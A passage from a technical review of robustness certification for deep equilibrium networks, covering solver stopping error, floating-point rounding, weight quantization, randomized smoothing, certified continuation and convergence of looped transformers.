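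Verification of feedforward networks has become a much larger field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field's yearly competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025. In 2026 it had 11 teams and 30 benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses an equilibrium network. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and was built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. A lack of programmers is therefore unlikely to be the reason such tools don't support equilibrium networks.

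The networks in the competition are also much larger than Craft's. The benchmarks include residual networks with around 20 layers and up to 3.8 million parameters, small vision transformers, and an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Craft's largest fully connected network has about 656,000 weights, most of which connect pixels to neurons, and its largest network overall has 800 neurons. But counting neurons understates the difficulty of verifying a monDEQ, because the verifier has to pass a set through the same neurons at every solver step, and over 40 steps 800 neurons amount to 32,000 ReLUs.

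Certified accuracy is harder to compare. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, Ladner and colleagues report 66.04% for a seven-layer convolutional network, and De Palma reports an average of 64.43% for the same type of network with a different training method. Craft's best figure is 29%, but the feedforward networks were all trained with interval bounds in the objective. When De Palma trained the same architecture only against attacks, the network still classified 73.26% of test images correctly under a strong attack, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500.

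Most of the difference between 29% and 66% may therefore come from training rather than from the verifier or the architecture. The monDEQs had no robustness training, yet Craft still certified most of the CIFAR-10 images that withstood the attack. They were also small and had low accuracy on unperturbed images, which may have made them easier to verify. Müller and colleagues did not try the fairer comparison of training a monDEQ with interval bounds on part of each ball, as SABR does for feedforward networks, and then certifying it with Craft.

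## The exact fixpoint and the computed answer

Craft's certificates, like all the others so far, apply to the exact fixpoint z*, which a computer rarely reaches. The solver stops after finitely many steps, the arithmetic rounds almost every result, and the device may store each weight with only a few bits. Each of these errors can change the score gap by at most a bounded amount. To cover the deployed program, a verifier has to prove that the gap at the fixpoint exceeds the sum of these bounds throughout the perturbation ball.

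### How far from the fixpoint the solver stops

A program can stop its solver after a fixed number of steps or, as *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* describes, once the last change ‖z_k − z_{k−1}‖ falls below a tolerance τ. The last change can be small even when the state is far from the fixpoint, because a small step size α also makes the changes small. In the two-neuron example at (0.2, 0.5), forward-backward splitting with α = 0.001 moves the state by 0.00076 in its first step from zero. With τ = 0.001, the program would stop there and return an output of 0.0004, although the output at the fixpoint is 0.0385.

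The contraction factor ρ of the solver step corrects for this. Since a step leaves z* where it is,

‖z_k − z*‖ ≤ ρ‖z_{k−1} − z*‖ ≤ ρ‖z_{k−1} − z_k‖ + ρ‖z_k − z*‖,

and therefore

‖z_k − z*‖ ≤ ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖z_k − z_{k−1}‖.

Stopping early can lower the score gap by at most ‖c‖₂ρτ/(1 − ρ), where c is the gap's readout weights. This bound is the same for every input in the ball because the program applies the same stopping test to all of them.

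In the two-neuron example with α = 0.1, the allowance is 1.47τ. The lowest exact output on the ball of radius 0.05 is 0.0154, so the certificate also holds for the program's output at any tolerance τ up to 0.0104. With τ = 0.001, the computed output is at least 0.0139 everywhere in the ball. The bound is nearly tight here because the true distance to the fixpoint equals the length of the last step. With α = 0.001, the allowance rises to 0.28, which is far too large for a certificate.

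Many programs also limit the number of steps, and a run that reaches this limit has not passed the test. The designer can rule this out by checking that the limit is high enough for every input in the ball. In the example, the first step has length at most 0.0854 and each later step is about half as long as the previous one, so eight steps always suffice for τ = 0.001.

For solvers without a known contraction factor, such as Broyden's method, the monotonicity margin gives a similar bound. Take the solver's last state z and apply the network's equation once more to get z⁺ = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b). This can also be written as

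z⁺ = ReLU(Wz⁺ + Ux + b + W(z − z⁺)),

so z⁺ is the exact fixpoint of a network whose input term differs by W(z − z⁺). A change in the input term moves the fixpoint by at most 1/m times its own length, which gives

‖z⁺ − z*‖ ≤ ‖W(z − z⁺)‖/m.

A program that returns z⁺ can compute this bound for each input, however it found z.

Müller and colleagues argue that certificates for exact fixpoints are stronger than certificates for a particular solver, because solvers converge to the fixpoint with arbitrary precision. But a certificate for a program with a given tolerance must still allow for the program's error, and the appendix of their paper bounds this error for their square-root program. That program returns a positive number s once |s² − 1/x| is below 10⁻⁸. They prove that s is then within √10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁴ of the exact value 1/√x, and they widen Craft's set by this amount on both sides so that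 it contains every number the program can return. For x from 16 to 20, the range for √x grows only from [3.983, 4.493] to [3.982, 4.495].

Even this small widening is larger than necessary. The difference s² − 1/x is the product of s − 1/√x and s + 1/√x, and the second factor is at least 0.2 for x up to 25, so the error is below 5 · 10⁻⁸. Müller and colleagues expect similar results for many other stopping tests but do not derive one for monDEQs. For these networks, a verifier can use the bound with ρ/(1 − ρ), either enlarging the final set of states by that distance or subtracting the allowance from the score gap.

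### Rounding during the iteration

Rounding adds a small error to every solver step. If this error is at most δ in length, the same derivation gives

‖z_k − z*‖ ≤ (ρ‖z_k − z_{k−1}‖ + δ)/(1 − ρ).

This bound does not depend on the number of steps, because each step shrinks the errors from earlier steps. In a feedforward network, by contrast, rounding errors can accumulate from layer to layer. For the two-neuron example in single precision, which keeps about seven decimal digits, rounding changes the output by less than 10⁻⁵.

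In other networks, rounding can change the predicted class. For example, we can add a third neuron to the example, z₃ = ReLU(10⁶), with no connections to the other two, and have the readout add z₃ to the output and then subtract 10⁶. The network is still monotone, now with a margin of 1, and its output is unchanged in exact arithmetic. But single-precision numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so even if the solver computes z₃ exactly, adding it to z₁ − z₂ rounds the result to a multiple of 0.0625. At the centre of the ball, 0.0385 becomes 0.0625 and the network predicts class 1. At the corner (0.15, 0.55), 0.0154 becomes 0 and it predicts class 0. Exact-arithmetic robustness certificates for this ball therefore do not hold for the program.

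A program that cancelled the two large numbers first would give the right answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) identifies this dependence on the order of operations, along with the choice of precision, as a main difficulty in verifying deployed networks. A sound bound on δ has to cover every order the hardware may use.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) used a similar manipulation on feedforward networks. The certifier under test computes Lipschitz certificates in exact arithmetic, and its code is formally verified. On ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 · 10⁻⁸ and 2 · 10⁻⁶. Murray then added 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier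 approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently.

Increasing the Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the exact constant and separately bounds the rounding error at every input in the ball. The score gap must then exceed the sum of the allowances for the input perturbation and for rounding. The method covers only feedforward networks. For a monDEQ, one could bound the rounding error of a single solver step in the same way and use that bound as δ.

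### Storing the weights with few bits

Quantization rounds the weights to a small set of values so that the network needs less memory and can use faster arithmetic. Unlike stopping the solver early, it changes the fixpoint itself, and a stopping test cannot detect this. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) reports that quantization ruined an equilibrium transformer's predictions, yet the solver still converged, reaching a residual 481 times smaller than the full-precision model's.

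For monDEQs, Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, bound the effect of quantization using the margin. Let W + ΔW be the rounded matrix. For any vector d,

dᵀ(I − W − ΔW)d ≥ m‖d‖² − dᵀΔWd ≥ (m − ‖ΔW‖₂)‖d‖².

So the margin falls by at most ‖ΔW‖₂, and if ‖ΔW‖₂ < m, the rounded network still has exactly one fixpoint for every input. To find out how far the fixpoint moves, let d be the new fixpoint minus the old one. Subtracting their equations, as in the proof of uniqueness, leaves ΔWz* as the only difference between the two problems, and

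(m − ‖ΔW‖₂)‖d‖² ≤ dᵀΔWz* ≤ ‖d‖ · ‖ΔW‖₂ · ‖z*‖.

The relative shift ‖d‖/‖z*‖ is therefore at most ‖ΔW‖₂/(m − ‖ΔW‖₂).

Li, Leong and Chaffey tested this on an MNIST network with 100 neurons and 98.22% accuracy. They made the margin a trainable parameter, which ended at 0.227, and then rounded W to different numbers of bits.

| Bits per weight | ‖ΔW‖₂/m | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.36 | no convergence within 2,000 steps |
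| 4 | 2.66 | no convergence within 2,000 steps |
| 5 | 1.25 | converges in about 1,730 steps |
| 8 | 0.15 | converges in about 450 steps, accuracy practically unchanged |

The five-bit network converged although ‖ΔW‖₂ was larger than m. The bound assumes that the rounding error acts in the worst possible direction, but the rounded matrix still had a margin of 0.045. Computing this margin directly is therefore better, and it takes one eigenvalue computation.

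At four bits, the margin had fallen to −0.142. Li, Leong and Chaffey recovered convergence by rounding the weights throughout training, so that training could compensate for the rounding. The four-bit network then reached 96.78% accuracy with a margin of 0.006. The positive margin guarantees a unique fixpoint but only loosely bounds the computed state's distance from it. If L = ‖I − W‖₂ is still close to the original network's 1.845, the factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is almost 200,000 at the best step size. A relative change of 10⁻⁵, the tolerance in these experiments, would then not guarantee that the solver is close to the fixpoint.

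The stopping error also affects the test of the shift bound. The bound held for 99.1% of the sampled inputs at six bits but for only 91.3% at sixteen bits, where the predicted shift is much smaller. The theorem is correct, but it concerns exact fixpoints, and the experiment compared computed ones. At sixteen bits, the shift should be at most 0.057% of ‖z*‖, but a relative change of 10⁻⁵ in the last step allows a stopping error of about 0.13% with the original network's margin and the best step size.

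A positive margin is sufficient for well-posedness, meaning a unique fixpoint for every input, but the paper is wrong to call it "both necessary and sufficient". The two-layer network has a margin of −0.5 and is still well-posed. El Ghaoui and colleagues show that a triangular W with ReLU gives a unique fixpoint exactly when all its diagonal entries are below 1, whatever the other entries are. Feedforward networks meet this condition because their diagonal entries are zero. The quantizer maps zero to zero, so they still have a unique fixpoint after rounding.

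The four-bit network with a margin of −0.142 may therefore still have had a unique fixpoint that the solver failed to reach. The network has only 100 neurons, so it would be feasible to search for a diagonal matrix Λ that meets the uniqueness condition of Revay and colleagues. If such a matrix exists, rescaling the neurons would restore a positive margin, and with it a solver that is guaranteed to converge.

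### Extending a certificate to the rounded network

Li, Leong and Chaffey do not certify perturbation balls, but their shift bound makes it possible to carry a certificate over. Suppose a verifier has proved that the full-precision score gap is at least γ throughout the ball, and that ‖z*‖ is at most R there. The gap of the rounded network is then at least

γ − ‖c‖₂ · R · ‖ΔW‖₂/(m − ‖ΔW‖₂).

Either Craft's final set or the inequality ‖z*‖ ≤ ‖Ux + b‖/m gives a value for R. If the device also rounds U and b, the term ‖ΔUx + Δb‖/(m − ‖ΔW‖₂) must be added to the shift before multiplying by ‖c‖₂. Rounding the readout requires an additional error term.

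In the two-neuron example, suppose each entry of W changes by at most 0.05, so ‖ΔW‖₂ ≤ 0.1. The fixpoint then moves by at most 0.1/4.9, or about 2%, of its length, and that length is at most 0.168 on the ball. The stopping allowance has to use the rounded network's contraction factor, which is at most 0.54.

| For the ball of radius 0.05 | Output |
|---|---|
| Lowest exact output, full precision | 0.0154 |
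| Allowance for rounded weights | 0.0048 |
| Allowance for stopping at τ = 0.001 | 0.0017 |
| Allowance for single-precision arithmetic | below 0.00001 |
| Guaranteed output of the program | at least 0.0088 |

The certificate still holds, with more than half of its original gap left. On larger networks, the allowance for rounded weights can be too large for the certificate to hold. For the MNIST network at eight bits, the bound on the relative shift is 18%, so an image remains certified only if γ exceeds 0.18 · ‖c‖₂ · R. The measured shifts were on average three to five times smaller than the bounds.

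If the rounded weights are known, verifying the rounded network itself avoids this loss. That network is an ordinary monDEQ as long as its margin is positive, so Craft or any other monDEQ verifier can handle it. The shift bound is more useful when one certificate has to cover several number formats, or when the final rounding is not yet fixed.

Rounding the states is a separate problem because the error recurs at every step. If the 100 neurons of the MNIST network take values up to 1 and the solver rounds them to multiples of 1/128, δ can be as large as 0.039. Dividing by 1 − ρ gives an error bound of about 5 for the state, which is too large to be useful. A network with a small margin may therefore tolerate eight-bit weights but still need more precise states.

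### A certificate for the limit may cover no finite run

In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar described a related problem in recurrent models such as Mamba, which read text one token at a time and update a state with each one. They compute interval bounds for a model that reads the same passage repeatedly, with possibly different perturbations each time, and then reads a document to classify. One of their certificates applies to the limit of infinitely many repetitions, and they point out that it does not cover any finite number.

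Their example has a single state that starts at h = 0 and follows the rule

h ← 0.5h + u, with u between 0.9 and 1.1 at every step.

In the limit, h lies between 1.8 and 2.2. If the model gives the right answer exactly when h is above 1.45, the limit is safe by at least 0.35. But suppose the model reads one token of context and one of document, with u = 0.9 for each. Then h is 0.9 after the first token and 1.35 after the second, so the answer is wrong.

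The limit bound fails here because it no longer depends on the starting state. With u = 0.9 throughout, the state after k steps is 1.8 · (1 − 2⁻ᵏ), which is below 1.8 for every finite k, so the run approaches the interval [1.8, 2.2] but never enters it. The answer is right from the third step on, but the limit certificate cannot establish this because it contains no information about how quickly the run approaches the interval.

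A certificate that holds for every number of repetitions needs a uniform bound, a set that contains the states of runs of any length. In the example, this is the interval from 0.9 to 2.2. It correctly gives no certificate for a threshold of 1.45, but it would give one for 0.875. The disadvantage of a uniform bound is that it has to contain the whole path from the starting state to the limit, even with no perturbation. For models without robust training, at a perturbation size of 10⁻⁸, Xie and Alanwar certified 84% to 93.5% of documents in the limit but at most 0.5% uniformly. Training with the uniform bound helped considerably, and one type of small model then had uniform certificates for 72.2% of documents, with an accuracy of 83.7%.

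The same warning applies to a monDEQ if its program stops after a fixed number of steps without checking how close it is to the fixpoint. In the two-neuron example, forward-backward splitting with α = 0.25 converges quickly, but at the corner (0.15, 0.55), the state after two steps from zero is (0.106, 0.119), which gives an output of −0.0125 and the wrong class. The output is 0.022 after three steps and 0.0154 in the limit. A correct certificate for the fixpoint therefore does not cover the two-step program.

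However, a monDEQ has the advantage that its program can continue until it passes its stopping test, while the length of the text determines how many steps a recurrent model takes. The allowance ‖c‖₂ρτ/(1 − ρ) then covers every run that passes, regardless of how many steps it takes.

The allowance is unnecessary if the solver starts inside a suitable set. Xie and Alanwar note that their limit bound also covers finite runs if it contains the starting state, because no later step can leave it. Containment gives the same guarantee for a monDEQ's program that starts in the outer set S. In the two-neuron example, S can be the tilted square, which contains only states with positive outputs. A program that started inside it, at (0.123, 0.085), and used α = 0.1 would therefore classify the whole ball correctly no matter when it stopped. The usual starting state, zero, lies outside this square.

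The tighter sets that Craft computes after containment cover only runs that start in S and take at least as many steps as Craft did. The deployed program must also use the same solver and step size as Craft throughout. If Craft changes either after containment, its final set is guaranteed to contain the fixpoints but may miss states at which the program could stop, so the certificate needs the stopping allowance.

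## Equilibrium models without the monotone guarantee

Most DEQs, including the large image models and the looped language models of 2026, have no monotone constraint. They may have several fixpoints for a given input, or none, so their output can depend on how the solver runs. A certificate for such a network has to specify the solver, its settings and its starting state.

### Opposite certificates for the same ball

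A single neuron from *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* is enough to show the problem:

z = tanh(2z + x).

The model has three fixpoints for any input x between about −0.53 and 0.53. Let z be the score gap of class 1, and suppose the program uses plain iteration on the ball of inputs from −0.4 to 0.4. If z is between 0.8 and 1, the next state is between tanh(1.2) ≈ 0.83 and tanh(2.4) ≈ 0.98. A run that starts at z = 1 therefore never goes below 0.8, which proves that the whole ball belongs to class 1. By symmetry, a run that starts at z = −1 never goes above −0.8, which proves that the ball belongs to class 0. Both proofs are valid because each applies only to the program with that starting point. A run that starts at z = 0 has no certificate for any ball around x = 0, because it ends near 0.96 for tiny positive inputs and near −0.96 for tiny negative ones.

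These proofs use containment but not monotonicity. Monotonicity lets a verifier look for containment in any set, as Craft does. For a general DEQ, the set must contain the program's starting state, or every state the program can reach after some number of unrolled steps.

Lipschitz bounds can fail for these models. If the run starts at 1 and x falls below about −0.533, the upper fixpoint disappears and the final state drops from 0.71 to −0.99. Because the output jumps there, it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

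### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any architecture and can be applied without determining which fixpoint the solver finds. It treats the whole program, including the solver, as a base classifier that returns a class for any input. The smoothed classifier repeatedly adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often.

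Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns the winning class on a noisy copy of x. If p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier returns the same class at every ℓ2 distance below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established this guarantee in 2019. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all base classifiers with the same p at x, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of returning the winning class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below R.

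The exact value of p is unknown, so the certifier estimates it from samples. Gao and colleagues, who first applied smoothing to DEQs, use 10,000 noisy copies per image and accept a 0.1% chance of error. If σ is 0.5 and the network assigns 9,000 of those copies to the winning class, then p is at least 0.890 with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.890) is about 1.23, the certified radius is 0.5 · 1.23 ≈ 0.61.

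Even a unanimous vote proves only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 1.60 for σ = 0.5. For σ = 0.12 the limit is 0.38, so Gao and colleagues report no certificates at a radius of 0.5 for that noise level. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, their large model's accuracy fell from 86% at σ = 0.12 to 67% at σ = 0.5 and 48% at σ = 1.

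The votes come from the states the program actually computes, so the certificate needs no separate allowance for stopping the solver early. But it applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a single run of the DEQ on the original image may still be easy to attack.

### Reusing the previous fixpoint

Smoothing a DEQ is difficult because it takes so much computation. At 30 solver steps per copy, the 10,000 noisy copies of a single image require 300,000 steps. Gao and colleagues measured 12.89 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for their large model and 88.33 seconds per ImageNet image, on an A100 GPU.

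The noisy copies all come from the same image, so their fixpoints should be close together. Serialized randomized smoothing therefore starts the solver for each batch after the first from the final states of the previous batch instead of from zero. The first batch needs a full run, but later batches take only one to three steps.

However, the votes are no longer independent, as the confidence bound on p assumes. In the extreme case, the solver would return its starting state unchanged, every vote would copy the first, and 10,000 votes would contain no more information than one. A network with several fixpoints can produce a milder version of this error, because starting near one fixpoint can keep the solver there when starting from zero would have led to another.

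Gao and colleagues correct for this by checking a random subsample. They solve those copies again from zero with the standard solver and count how many votes for the winning class change. From this they compute an upper confidence bound p_m on the share of such votes that the standard solver would not confirm. They then remove that share from the total:

effective votes = (1 − p_m) · votes for the winning class.

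The bound on p uses only the effective votes. Each of the two statistical estimates gets half of the permitted error probability, so the guarantee again holds with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee applies to the smoothed version of the standard program, which starts from zero.

In the example with 9,000 votes, suppose the standard solver confirms all 1,000 votes in the subsample. The share of the 9,000 votes that it would not confirm could still be as high as 0.76%, which leaves 8,932 effective votes and lowers the radius from 0.61 to 0.59. The correction has a larger effect on near-unanimous votes, where it lowers the maximum radius from 1.60 to about 1.15.

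The results below are for the large CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.5. The solver is Anderson acceleration, which combines several past states to approach a fixpoint faster.

| Method | Steps per copy | Accuracy | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 | 67% | 45% | 23% | 12.89 |
| Standard | 5 | 50% | 32% | 15% | 2.59 |
| Standard | 1 | 28% | 13% | 5% | 1.06 |
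| Serialized | 3 | 66% | 45% | 23% | 2.55 |
| Serialized | 1 | 63% | 45% | 22% | 1.79 |

Only the one-step version reaches the advertised speedup of up to seven times, and it loses four points of accuracy. The three-step version is five times faster and loses almost no accuracy. On ImageNet, the one-step version was six times faster and the three-step version three times faster.

Gao and colleagues also report serialized certificates for 11% to 12% of images at a radius of 1.5. These do not follow from their formula, which with 10,000 copies gives a radius of at most about 1.43, even if the standard solver rechecks and confirms every vote. The results at smaller radii do not have this problem.

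Most of the correction would be unnecessary for a monDEQ because its fixpoint does not depend on the starting state. If the solver runs close enough to convergence, reusing old states changes only the small stopping error.

### Do implicit models need their own methods?

Smoothing has certified a DEQ at least as well as a conventional network without any theory of fixpoints, which seriously challenges the idea that DEQs need one. Gao and colleagues trained a DEQ and a ResNet-110, an ordinary 110-layer network, under the same conditions. The DEQ had a certified accuracy of 45% at a radius of 0.5 and 23% at a radius of 1, compared with 41% and 23% for the ResNet-110.

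Smoothing also compares well with the methods designed for monDEQs, even in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 around a CIFAR-10 image fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.43. With σ = 0.25, Gao and colleagues certified 47% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and therefore at least 47% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, where Craft's best result was 29 of 100 images. The comparison is biased towards smoothing, because Gao and colleagues trained larger networks on noisy images, while Craft's networks had no robustness training. Feedforward networks trained with interval bounds reach about 66%.

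But the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the DEQ itself, and the smoothed classifier has to run the solver many times for every prediction. With a 0.1% error probability per image, up to ten of 10,000 certificates may be false on average, which may be acceptable for a benchmark but not for a safety argument. So ℓ2 certificates for an image classifier don't require a special method if the extra runs are practical. The verifier still has to handle the fixpoint equation to prove a deterministic statement about the network's own output. The serialized version also depends on that equation, since it can reuse a state only if the solver can start from anywhere. Gao and colleagues note that they cannot apply this version directly to other architectures.

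### Following one fixpoint from a known start

Certified continuation takes the opposite approach and specifies which fixpoint counts as the answer. In *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (September 2026), Borisevich starts from an input whose fixpoint is known and gradually changes that input into the one of interest, following the fixpoint as it moves.

Let s run from 0 to 1 along this path of inputs x(s), and write the fixpoint equation as

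H(s, z) = z − φ(Wz + Ux(s) + b) = 0,

where φ is a smooth activation such as tanh. Differentiating along the path gives the fixpoint's velocity:

dz/ds = −H_z⁻¹H_s,

where H_z and H_s are the derivatives of H with respect to z and s. The method needs a bounded region of states with no solution on its boundary at any point of the path. At every solution inside the region, H_z must be invertible, with ‖H_z⁻¹‖ ≤ K and ‖H_s‖ ≤ B. The fixpoint then moves at a speed of at most KB. It cannot escape through the boundary or vanish, because an invertible H_z always allows the solution to continue a little further. Exactly one branch of fixpoints therefore connects the known start to the final input.

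A computer follows the branch in small stages. Let r be small enough that one Newton step, taken within r of the fixpoint, leaves at most a quarter of the previous error plus r/8 for rounding. Let each stage be short enough that the fixpoint moves by at most r/2. A computed state within r/2 of the old fixpoint is then within r of the new one, and one Newton step brings it within r/4 + r/8 = 3r/8 of the new fixpoint. This is less than r/2, so the next stage can begin. Extra Newton steps at the end, with finer rounding, give any desired accuracy.

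The neuron z = tanh(2z + x) has a fixpoint at z = 0.957 on the upper branch when x = 0. On this branch, H_z is 2z² − 1 and stays above 0.52 as x falls to −0.4, so K is about 1.9. Since B is about 0.095, the fixpoint moves by at most 0.18. It actually moves by 0.085, to 0.873.

The method fails at x ≈ −0.533, where H_z reaches zero. At this point, called a fold, the upper fixpoint merges with the middle one and both disappear. An extension passes through folds by measuring progress along the curve of solutions instead of along the input, so the input can reverse direction. Borisevich tested it on this neuron, starting at z = −0.8 and x ≈ 0.50 and ending at x = −0.51. The extended method followed the curve through two folds to z = 0.788. A comparison run that lowered x while correcting the state ended at z = −0.986. Both final states solve the equation almost exactly, so a residual test does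 not show which one is the requested answer. The experiment used floating-point arithmetic without rigorous error bounds, so it illustrates the method but is not a certified run.

The proof assistant Lean has checked the quantitative core of the theory, including the finite tracker and the main geometric content of the fold theorem. It has not checked the theorem on assembling a whole path automatically, some of the computation-time bounds or the numerical experiments. The Lean proofs also do not show that a particular network meets the conditions. Someone has to supply K and the other bounds, which can be difficult to find. Borisevich derives K for a family of block-structured networks, but the derivation assumes that all neurons in a block have the same activation slope, which is generally not true of ordinary tanh neurons. If the checks fail or the time budget runs out, the method returns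 "inconclusive", which does not imply that the network lacks a unique fixpoint.

A successful run certifies, for one input, that the computed state is within a stated distance of the selected fixpoint. It does not rule out other fixpoints or cover a perturbation ball, which contains infinitely many inputs that are not on the path.

The same conditions could support a ball certificate if they held for every input in the ball. Along a straight path from the centre, ‖H_s‖ is at most ‖U‖₂ε, because tanh's slope never exceeds 1. The selected fixpoint would therefore move by at most K‖U‖₂ε, which is the monotone bound with K in place of 1/m. For the neuron, the calculation above covers the whole ball from −0.4 to 0.4 and shows that the upper fixpoint stays above 0.77. This certifies a branch of solutions, so one would still have to show that the deployed solver ends on that branch, as the containment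 argument does for a run that starts at 1.

### Looped transformers

The most active work on fixpoint models in 2026 is on looped transformers, which apply the same block of transformer layers repeatedly and can run more iterations on harder inputs. Some explicitly search for a fixpoint. In the models of Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, an ordinary transformer produces a starting state, and Anderson acceleration refines it until the relative residual is small or the solver reaches its step limit. As training proceeds, these starting states move closer to the fixpoint, so removing the solver after training does little harm.

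*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović et al., 2026) presents FPRM, a model with 7 million parameters that stops iterating when its relative residual falls below a threshold, 0.1 in the experiments. It solves 94.2% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of difficult Sudokus. The paper proves that the loop converges to a unique fixpoint if its feedback is weak enough, but training does not enforce this condition, and on some inputs the state oscillates. To counter this, FPRM reduces the step size when progress stalls, the same damping that makes forward-backward splitting converge.

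A low residual threshold does not guarantee that the model has found a fixpoint. In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) ran the public FPRM model on 1,000 puzzles. It solved 89% of them, but none of its final states had a relative residual below 0.001, and the median was 0.031. On one puzzle they examined closely, the step size was still about 0.99 when the model stopped. Near that state, each update increased the error by 3% in its dominant direction, while any step size below 0.966 would have reduced it. The answer was still correct, because a decoded digit can stay the same while the underlying state keeps changing.

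Daulbaev and colleagues built a model whose state is a set of probability distributions, one for each cell of a Sudoku puzzle. Every update returns another such set, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixpoint exists for any weights. Unlike the monotone guarantee, this does not ensure that the fixpoint is unique, and nothing ensures that the iteration converges. The model solves 95.1% of Sudoku-Extreme, though on a few puzzles it settled on a stable, incorrect grid.

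Larger language models differ in whether they converge. According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the states of the looped model Huginn approach fixpoints, while those of Ouro, another looped model, do not. The training method affects how well a model performs when run for more loops than it was trained with. When Huang and colleagues trained a model at a fixed depth of five loops and backpropagated through all of them, running it for 64 loops raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 25%. Backpropagating through only the last two loops limited the increase to 2%.

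In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) measured convergence for each token. The average KL divergence between successive output distributions fell from 0.39 at the second loop to 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. About 10% of tokens were still changing noticeably at the eighth loop, the average depth in training, and 0.1% at the sixteenth. These figures come from one training run of one small model and cover only the inputs tested, not every input in a region.

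The theory is also mostly local. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves that a smooth looped network that receives its input only at the start has, for almost all weights, at most countably many fixpoints. The input can then only affect which fixpoint in this fixed set the network reaches. Supplying the input again at every loop lets the fixpoint vary with it, and normalising the state after each loop helps make nearby states converge. But convergence from nearby states does not establish whether other fixpoints exist or which inputs lead to them.

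*Parcae* (2026) comes closest to a built-in constraint. In its experiments, training converged when the largest absolute eigenvalue of the loop's linear part stayed below 1 and diverged when it reached 1. This condition does not bound the nonlinear transformer layers in the same loop, so it does not guarantee a unique fixpoint. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) instead encourages contraction with a training penalty, because contraction is difficult to guarantee in a looped transformer.

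As of early December 2026, no looped transformer appears to have a robustness certificate or a monotone design. Attention computes the weights between tokens from the current state, so a transformer has no single matrix W to constrain.
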